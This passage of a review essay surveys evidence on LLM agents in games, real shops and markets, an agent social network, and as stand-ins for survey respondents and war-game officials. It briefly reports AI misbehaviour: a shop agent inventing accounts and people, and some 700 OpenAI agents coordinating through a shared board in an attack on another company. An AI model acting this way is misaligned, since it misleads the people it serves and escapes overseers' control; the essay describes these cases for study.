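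When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan earned more at each level of risk but kept paying the same amount, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain their choices. Sun and colleagues distinguished wrong beliefs from failures to act on correct ones in single agents, and here the failure is mostly in the action. Better reasoning may therefore change little if the agent doesn't act on its conclusions. The test provides weaker evidence about the strongest reasoners, because it used models meant for cheap use at scale, and Qwen and Grok ran in versions that don't reason at length.

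This weakness does not show in games between copies of the same model, because a group of agents that always pay an equal share looks perfectly cooperative when the risk is high. But when Huynh and colleagues placed one agent among five programs that never paid, so that the group could not reach its target, every model still paid something, although the sensible choice was to pay nothing. In mixed groups, a single agent that stopped paying in the last round often caused the whole group to miss its target, because the others had paid exactly their share and no more.

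Which model wins in the long run depends on how agents are replaced. Within one group, everyone faces the same disaster, so the agent that contributed least has the highest expected earnings unless the disaster is certain. If agents in a population of six copy whoever earns most, the least generous model takes over and the group fails more often. In a simulated population of 30, with agents meeting in random groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. A company that keeps its highest-earning agents could therefore end up with free-riders or with fair contributors, depending on whether it compares agents within one team or across many.

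## Agents observed in real use

In an experiment, researchers decide what the people or agents dealing with an agent can do. A customer in Erlei and Meub's market could choose a seller or stay out, but couldn't claim that the seller had promised a discount. Real customers can say anything, and an agent that believes their false claims can lose real money. Observing agents in real use can therefore reveal weaknesses that no experimenter thought to test for. But several things usually change at once, and nobody measures how well an agent with all the facts would have done.

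### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

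The shop lost money. Its customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, talked Claudius into many discounts and some free items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned a 25% staff discount that almost every customer could get, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

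Claudius also acted on facts it had made up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It reported a conversation with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and the next morning said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode.

Claudius refused customers' orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant ordinary requests, such as those for discounts.

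### New tools and a manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records of customers and collect payment before placing an order. Its prompt also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss became rare.

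Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO", an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This fits Ao and colleagues' result that a critic that rereads the same material cannot raise a group's best possible performance. An agent with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful.

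Claudius still accepted unchecked claims. While customers were voting on a name for the CEO, it accepted without evidence an employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". It eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the shop's actual CEO. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

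Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract locking in the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against such contracts. They could have found that law by searching, but no search would have shown how the employees had voted. For that, Claudius needed a ballot that it could count itself.

### Why the improvement is hard to explain

The model, tools, instructions and number of agents all changed between the two phases, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent were just as easy to persuade. A controlled test would have to compare the old and new versions with equally determined customers.

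Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit both versions. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The profits in Anthropic's own office are therefore a poor guide to how the shop would do among strangers. The accounts mostly describe customers' memorable successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

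Newer models have also struggled to run real businesses. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with human baristas. Mona arranged permits, electricity and hiring advertisements competently. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona had lost information about earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text the model could read at once. By November the café still made no profit. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

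In a test that began on November 30, 2026, three of the newest models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The averages and totals below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
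|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. The result is weak evidence of whether the models could run a business, because many new businesses lose money in their first three days, and no people started similar ones for comparison.

### Trading on behalf of employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined real goods with a controlled comparison. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and haggled with the others on Slack without asking the employee for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods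 afterward.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees did not know about the difference. Because the models were assigned at random, comparing results can measure how much the stronger model helped.

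| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +7 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of more than $2 is substantial. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less certain than the number of deals because they cover only completed sales. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

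Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but there is less evidence for this than for the disadvantage itself. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Employees rated both models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair and each end meant unfair to one side. If the ends stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages would hide the difference between the models, because a better agent gets better deals both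 as buyer and as seller, and the two effects would cancel out.

Anthropic's worry is still reasonable. These employees could compare four sets of results, but a person who sends one agent to a real market sees only one price and can't tell what a better agent would have got.

The agents sometimes lacked facts about the people they represented. One bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents could not ask follow-up questions afterward.

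Anthropic's account doesn't compare the 186 deals with the best possible set of trades among the more than 500 items on offer, so it is hard to say whether the agents found most of the worthwhile trades or only a few. Calculating that best set would require everyone's asking prices and limits, and the interviews provided much of this information. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so unlike the businesses in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace, which did manipulate agents, they had little reason to do so.

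### Agents that post and reply

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in communities for different subjects. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents on the site form lasting exchanges when nobody gives them a joint task. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first six weeks.

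Agents on Moltbook rarely replied back and forth. If a link is drawn from each agent to every agent it replied to, only 3.3% of the links also ran the other way, compared with 30% to 60% in human online communities. In 85.6% of the discussions, no comment received a reply. Only 8.6% of authors commented under their own posts, compared with 30% to 40% on Reddit. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found a similar share of two-way links, 4.1%, in a smaller collection.

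Some of the figures understate how sociable the agents were. One community held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of its posts were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These messages make up about 41% of all posts and were never meant to start a conversation. The website also returned only some of the replies in long discussions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues collected just 7,243 of these discussions in full. They also report that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post, but that would include jokes and thanks.

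The agents' instructions probably explain much of the rest. Most agents used a program that fetched a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carried out its steps. They kept no memory between sessions, so an agent wouldn't know that it had talked to another the day before. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found that most comments in the first week got no direct reply, and that replies usually came within seconds if they came at all. One would expect this pattern from agents that don't return to a discussion. Agents also ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

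### How much was the agents' own doing

Moltbook became famous because agents there appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post can do so at any time. Li therefore calculated, for each agent,

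standard deviation of the time between posts / average time between posts.

This measure is zero for an agent that posts exactly every four hours. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (above 1). None of the six famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The exact percentages are doubtful, because programs can post irregularly too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end, but took it as a sign of automation, since these agents often acted several times a minute. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. People may have been operating these agents, or their owners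 may just have been paying attention.

However, other evidence points to human influence on Moltbook. According to Li, a security flaw let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that owners write the files that determine what their agents discuss and how. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave on their own, whether they seem hostile or merely unsociable.

### Evidence of lasting exchange

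There is little sign so far that more time helps Moltbook's agents form relationships. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared the platform with early Reddit and found that some of the differences grew over the period it studied. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that agents' invitations to reply were associated with repeated exchanges between the same pairs, but does not claim that these are lasting relationships.

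Memory may affect whether agents form lasting relationships. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) put 50 agents with memories on three simulated platforms and let them decide whether to communicate, and with whom. In every run, the agents began by talking to many others and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. This was a simulation rather than real use, but researchers could repeat it, unlike Moltbook. It suggests that the lack of lasting exchange on Moltbook comes at least partly from how people set up the agents, not from a general inability of LLMs.

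Recent agents can also coordinate across a network without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the same attack on another company, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports its figures. By contrast, the small models of Berdoz and colleagues often could not agree on a number even when all of them were honest. The OpenAI agents were far more recent, and they had a practical reason to read each other's messages because they were all trying to get past the same kind of test. A single incident can't show how often agents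 would do this, or whether they would do it without such a reason.

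## What the evidence means for replacing people in research and planning

An agent's mistakes are harder to notice when it stands in for people than when it runs a shop. A shop's owner sees the losses, but researchers often use stand-ins to avoid collecting the human data that would reveal that the agent misrepresents people.

### What a stand-in has to reproduce

Suppose a city wants to know whether text-message reminders would get more people vaccinated against flu, and first tries the messages on a simulated population. The simulation could be right about some of the following, listed roughly from easy to hard, and wrong about the rest.

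| What the stand-ins must reproduce | In the vaccination example |
|---|---|
| The direction of an effect | Reminders raise the vaccination rate |
| Its size | They raise it by 2 percentage points, not 10 |
| The spread between individuals | Some people always go, some never would, and others are undecided |
| The rule by which people respond to others | How much likelier someone is to go once their friends have gone |
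| Behaviour under new conditions | What people do in an epidemic unlike any before |

Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the rows below it. Even a simulation with the right spread can be wrong about every person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that shuffling all the predicted answers to a question among the participants would leave their average and spread unchanged. Such errors might not matter to the city, which only needs totals, but they would matter a lot to a clinic that wants to know whom to telephone.

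### The same average and a different forecast

The spread can matter even to someone who only wants a total. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have.

Groups with the same average threshold for acting can behave differently. For example, ten neighbours might each get vaccinated only once a certain number of the others have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the average is 4.5. The person with a threshold of 0 gets vaccinated first, which prompts the next, and so on until all ten are vaccinated. If five people have a threshold of 4 and five have a threshold of 5, the average is still 4.5, but nobody gets vaccinated because everyone is waiting for others.

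The streets also need different policies. The first needs no campaign, but in the second, persuading three people adds only those three, while persuading four brings in everybody. A planner who knew only the average threshold could not tell the streets apart.

LLM agents in a population tend to behave alike. For example, Llama 4 agents on a lattice differed from each other only slightly more than chance would predict. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" and attribute it to training that rewards the most likely continuation of a text. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced people's most popular guesses, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

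A simulation can still work when its agents vary little. In Thomas Schelling's well-known model of housing, segregated neighbourhoods emerge even if everyone has the same mild preference for similar neighbours. Researchers need to know whether the outcome they are studying depends on unusual people, such as the first neighbour to move away.

### The case for stand-ins

The best evidence for stand-ins comes from agents that imitate particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one person at a time and predicted that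 person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The researchers removed questions that largely duplicated the interviews or other survey items.

| Source of the prediction | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Claude with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
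| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible ceiling, since people don't always give the same answer twice. An earlier version of the study became known for finding that interview-based agents were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. But giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% by this measure (59.3/79.5), so it is more informative to look at how much of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling the agents closed. The best agents closed about two thirds of it, which is a real achievement, and demographics alone closed almost none.

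Models can also forecast the results of experiments. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The model did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of the results may have been in its training text, but memorization probably doesn't fully explain such successes, because other studies found accurate forecasts for some experiments run after a model's training data ended.

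In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for a statistical model that used only demographics. Random guessing would score 50%. But on new questions, Claude's predicted answers were closer to the real ones than the small system's were.

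Agents can also answer further questions at little cost once they are built. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and a model can then answer new questions in that person's place. A researcher could use such agents to find a confusing question or drop the weakest of 50 messages before recruiting anybody. Mistakes at this stage do limited harm because the final study will still use people.

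### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether researchers would draw the same conclusions from language models' responses as from people's. In their experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models rated the same headlines in each participant's place, given the person's political affiliation and some other demographics. The researchers ran the same statistical analysis on every set of ratings.

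| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher people rate their own side's headlines than the other side's (points) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the AI verdict explains | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |

The AI verdict affected all three models in the same direction as it affected people, but the effect was much larger in Llama than in people. GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures, so the poor results come mostly from the two small models. This is not enough to conclude that a strong model solves the problem.

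The five experiments of Park and colleagues suggest otherwise. The researchers measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographics, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the human one. With interviews and surveys, it was still 4.9 times as large. The narrow spread of the simulated answers contributes to this, because dividing by a smaller number gives a larger *d*. The simulated and human effects ranked the experiments similarly (correlation 0.92), but five experiments are very few.

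Inflated effects make stand-ins dangerous for one common kind of piloting, which is deciding how many participants to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a simple experiment needs roughly

16/*d*²

people in each of its two groups. If the true effect is 0.2, that means 400 people per group. A simulation that inflated the effect 4.9 times would give 0.98 and recommend 17.

Researchers also can't correct every simulated effect by dividing it by five. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used records of real tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different versions of its headlines, and the raw LLM responses gave only 39% of the human effect. A realistic set of survey answers doesn't show that an LLM can estimate such effects either, a point made in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs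 can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

### Do richer descriptions capture individuals?

A model can score well on many questions without knowing anything about the person it imitates. If people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, predicting 60 for Ann will rarely be far off. Ahn and colleagues therefore tested only how well the model predicts each person's difference from the average. If Ann rates jazz at 80, the model has to predict that she is 20 points above the average.

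On four public datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these departures. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions on all four, but a researcher can only calculate that average after asking other people the same question. The share GPT-4.1 explained rose from 0.1% when it was given no description of the person to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of the person's earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

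People's inconsistency explains only some of this failure. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. The model explained about 5%. Most of what it missed was specific to the question, as when someone enjoys jazz more than most people but dislikes coriander.

Training GPT-4.1 on human answers widened its spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread but made it worse at capturing individual tastes. A researcher who checked only the spread would have thought the training had worked.

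These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose agents easily beat guessing the most common answer. The most likely explanation is that a description helps when it is relevant to the question. Park and colleagues estimated that their interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that models captured far more of people's individual views on policies than on other subjects. The newer model that Park and colleagues used may also have helped.

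The two studies agree on the economic games, which depend less on stated opinions. Even with interviews and surveys, Claude predicted people's choices no better than if it had guessed the average choice for everyone. The agents also stayed closer than people to the choices that earn the most money. A two-hour interview about someone's life may therefore help a lot in predicting their politics but little in predicting how they will treat a stranger when money is at stake.

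### When a correction is justified

Simulated effects can be useful even if they have the wrong size, provided that researchers know how to correct them. Persson and colleagues work out when this is possible. Let *W* be the version a person sees (0 or 1), *X* the person's known characteristics, *Y* the person's response and *Y*\* the model's response when it plays that person. From an experiment on people, researchers first learn

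μ(*x*, *y*\*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Y*\* = *y*\*],

the average human response that goes with a given simulated response. They can then estimate the effect on people from simulated responses alone:

E[μ(*X*, *Y*\*) | *W* = 1] − E[μ(*X*, *Y*\*) | *W* = 0].

Suppose each extra point of simulated interest in a headline has come with an extra 0.4 points of real interest. If a new headline raises simulated interest by 2 points, the estimated effect on real interest is 0.8 points.

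This works under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, requires that once we know *X* and *Y*\*, knowing which version the person saw gives no further information about *Y*. It fails if the change affects people in a way the model doesn't capture. For example, a new page design might load a second more slowly, which annoys people but doesn't affect the responses of a model that reads the finished page. The second condition, comparability, requires the link between simulated and human responses to be the same in the new simulation as in the data used for the correction. A link learned from news headlines may not hold for charity appeals.

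Random variation in the model's answers can also make the method underestimate effects. If the relationship is linear and a single answer contains as much random variation as useful information, the method finds only half the true effect. Averaging ten answers per person raises this to 91%.

On the Upworthy data, a flexible form of the correction closed the gap between 39% and the full human effect, but it needed human responses. Researchers can check surrogacy on past treatments, because if surrogacy holds, the corrected predictions should be right on average for each version. This check can disprove the assumption but can't prove that it will hold for a new treatment.

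This is a serious limit for planning, which often concerns policies that nobody has tried. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's AI strategy, mentions another simulation that gave a universal basic income to a society of more than 10,000 agents. No experiment on people can be used to correct the results for such a society. Planners can use the results to decide what to look for, but not as a forecast on their own.

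### Stand-ins for officials

Planners can rarely experiment on the people who would make decisions in an international crisis, so they use war games, in which players take the roles of governments. Replacing those players with models would let them run thousands of games instead of a few dozen.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison with experts. In 48 teams, 214 people with national security backgrounds played a game in which they advised the US president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence of a match, so these counts may overstate how similar the models were to the experts.

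One model wrote the whole discussion of each simulated team (an omniscient simulation), and its characters hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. Longer discussions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about as aggressive as the experts, but also made them choose more actions in total, which made them less like the experts.

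GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use an AI weapon for targeting, but all three models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. Later accounts have simplified this mixed result. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, summarises it as the models being significantly more aggressive than the experts.

It isn't clear that models escalate in general. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same from their own AI players, but the two nuclear-armed states at first avoided war. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), eight frontier models almost never used nuclear weapons but threatened to far more often, and their answers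 often changed between runs. A single game is therefore weak evidence of how even the model that played it would behave in another. Games between models are even weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis under human control, as War on the Rocks (2026) points out.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with students in four simulated crises, such as a dispute over Greenland. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

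The researchers conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis develops. But the scenario in which models and students agreed most, about a wildfire, had no second round. Its absence would lower the second-round average even if nothing else changed. Knowing how often two groups of students agree with each other would also help, since 30% agreement might be normal.

A realistic simulated opponent is useful even if it can't predict what a real one would do. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. The model invented a legal justification for the platform, which made the allies argue about how to respond, and it answered an attempted inspection with armed coast guard ships and staged media footage. The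 attachés and outside experts on Russia found its play coherent but too rational; for example, it never made a direct nuclear threat.

The model's caution may have come from its instructions, which penalised escalation and contained no profile of Putin's personal style. No team of human experts played Russia for comparison, so the study can't show whether the model was a better or worse substitute than experts would have been. The study supports using a model to confront officials with difficult choices in an exercise, but it gives no reason to rely on the model's moves as a forecast of Russia's.

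### Why interaction is harder to check

If one stand-in in a survey of 1,000 gives the wrong answer, the result shifts by a tenth of a percentage point and the other answers stay the same, but in a simulated group the others react to the mistake. Suppose a simulation of the first street of neighbours gets everything right except that the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first person gets vaccinated and nobody follows, so the forecast falls from ten vaccinations to one, even though the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

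Researchers also run out of human data to compare with the stand-ins' choices. Suppose a stand-in makes the same choice as the person it replaces 90% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that all of its first ten choices match is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For four players over five rounds, which is 20 choices, the chance is about 12%. Once the histories differ, the stand-ins face situations that the real group never reached, and nobody knows what the people would have done. Surveys don't have this problem, because everybody answers the same questions.

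Interactive experiments are also expensive to repeat. Players in a group influence each other, so the whole group counts as one independent observation. The 96 people who did Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks provided only 24 independent observations.

Errors can also cancel out and leave a total that looks right. Cooperation among Llama 4's agents changed over time in roughly the same way as among the Spanish students, but the agents responded differently to their neighbours. Researchers can partly address this problem by giving an agent the history of a real game and comparing its next move with the person's. This tests how the agent responds to others without letting errors build up, but it can't show how a group of such agents would behave, so researchers also need to test whole groups.

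### Reporting and limits on claims

The easiest improvement is for researchers to report how their simulations worked. Zhou and colleagues propose a one-page "simulation card" that lists the number of agents, what information was hidden between them, whether people took part, and whether the agents had features such as memory. It also covers the simulation's intended use, measures of success, ethical considerations and caveats. With such a card, readers of a war-game study, for example, would see at once that one model had written all the advisers' lines.

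The card's single entry for information asymmetry may not be enough. For a simulated sale, separate entries would be better for what the buyer, the seller and the judge could each see, and what each was told about the others. Such details can change the result, as the wording about who could hear whom may have done in the stag hunt. Researchers should also add entries for the model's version, the exact prompts and the source of any human comparison, which are all missing from the card.

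The right human benchmark depends on the claim. For a claim about individuals, a simulation should predict people's answers better than the most common or average answer does, and nearly as well as people's own earlier answers do. Ahn and colleagues also recommend comparing people's departures from the average separately from the average itself. For a claim about a market or a network, the researcher also needs to compare how much behavior varies and how participants respond to each other. In the expert market, for example, GPT-5.1's customers entered about as often as people did, but its sellers were far more uniform in their cheating than human sellers.

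Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with a human benchmark, and all 14 checked the average. Only nine also checked the spread, and most of those found that the agents varied less than people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between individuals, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

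When the spread is too narrow, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only broad patterns in the group, not exact percentages or explanations of what one agent did. If the average is wrong too, even the broad patterns may not apply to people. The city could therefore use stand-ins to discard reminders that nobody understands. Before it decides how many clinics to open, it should send the remaining reminders to some residents and count how many people turn up.
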